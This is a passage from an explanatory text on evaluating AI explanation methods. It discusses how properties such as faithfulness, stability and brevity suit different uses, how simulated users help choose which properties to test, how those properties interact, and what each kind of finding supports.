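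Researchers can also match properties to uses. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) listed the properties that researchers have proposed and asked explainability experts and crowdworkers how important each one is in different situations. They argue that an engineer debugging a model needs a faithful explanation, while a layperson getting advice from an AI may accept a less faithful one if it is short. Nofshin and colleagues add that an employee checking whether a loan model used gender illegally needs to see every factor, however small.

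| Use | Property it needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether the model used a forbidden feature | Faithfulness | Study with people (Nofshin and colleagues) |
| Predicting the model's output | Faithfulness | Study with people (Nofshin and colleagues) |
| Predicting the effect of a change to the input | Stability | Study with people (Nofshin and colleagues) |
| Knowing when not to rely on the AI | Showing how uncertain the AI is | Argument (Liao and colleagues) |
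| Learning about the world from the model | Stability and new information | Argument (Liao and colleagues) |

Liao and colleagues note that prediction tests can't show whether an explanation conveys uncertainty, because someone may predict a model's output exactly without knowing that the output is uncertain. They suggest showing people the explanation and asking them whether the output is uncertain.

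Nofshin and colleagues point out that their survey has a weakness because it records what people think would help them. The food study is a good reason to take that seriously, since most people in it preferred the explanations that helped them less when the AI was wrong.

#### Finding the properties a task needs

Testing every property on people is impractical. There are over 100 formulas for properties of explanations, and 23 for stability alone. Nofshin and colleagues therefore use simulated users to decide which ones to test:

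1. Write each property as a formula.
2. Build explanations that score as well as possible on a chosen property, instead of taking them from existing methods.
3. Have a simulated user do the task with each explanation.
4. Test the most promising properties on people.

The simulated user is a simple program with explicit assumptions about how people learn and remember. For example, the researcher can limit how much of an explanation the program takes in. Because the assumptions are explicit, it is easier to see why an explanation failed than it would be if the simulated user were a neural network or a language model.

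Nofshin and colleagues tried this with feature attributions on three tasks. Their simulations suggested that faithfulness matters for spotting forbidden features and predicting outputs, while stability matters for predicting the effect of a change. The simulations also suggested that the value of a short explanation depends on how much attention the user can spare. The study with people confirmed all these predictions.

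The simulated users predicted the behavior of the top-performing participants best, so the method may work less well for people who struggle with explanations, and they perhaps need the help most. Nobody can do any of the three tasks without an explanation, so the method also has not been tested on the problem in the food study, where people could ignore the explanation and follow the advice.

### When properties interact

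Single-property results may not add up to a verdict on a whole method, because the effect of one property can depend on another. Imagine that people predict the bank's decisions with these accuracies:

| | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 76% | 62% |
| Unfaithful | 60% | 60% |

A researcher who tested only short explanations would report that faithfulness adds 16 points. A company that then made its long explanations faithful would gain only 2 points. Shortening them without making them faithful would add nothing, but doing both would add 16 points, far more than the sum of the separate gains.

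Studies have found such interactions. In the bird study, the fit between the explanation and the AI's answer mattered more when the explanation consisted of pictures, and for experts a good fit was harmful when the AI was wrong. Nofshin and colleagues found that the benefit of brevity changed with the user's attention.

This is a strong objection to rating a method by adding up its scores on separate properties, but a weaker one to the tests themselves. Experimenters can vary two properties together to look for the most likely interactions. Ten properties at two levels each give 1,024 combinations, though, so nobody will test them all. The bank can use single-property results to decide which explanations are worth building, but it still has to test the finished explanation with loan officers on real files.

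### How much each finding supports

None of the findings below supports calling a model interpretable without saying to whom, on which inputs and for what purpose. The table assumes that each study was large enough and had suitable controls.

| Finding | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Simulation accuracy rose on new items, compared with a placebo | The content of the explanations helps people like these predict the model on inputs like these |
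| It also rose on items where the likely shortcuts fail | People learned something about the model's rule beyond those shortcuts |
| People named the input that changed the output | They know what that output depended on, according to that test |
| People rated their understanding higher | They feel that they understand the model better |
| People agreed with the explanations | They find the reasons convincing |
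| People agreed with faithful explanations more often than with unfaithful ones | They can partly tell the two apart in this set |
| The explanations passed a faithfulness test | They reflect the model in the sense that the test measures |
| Loan officers caught more errors with the explanations than with the outputs alone | The explanations help loan officers like these catch this model's errors |
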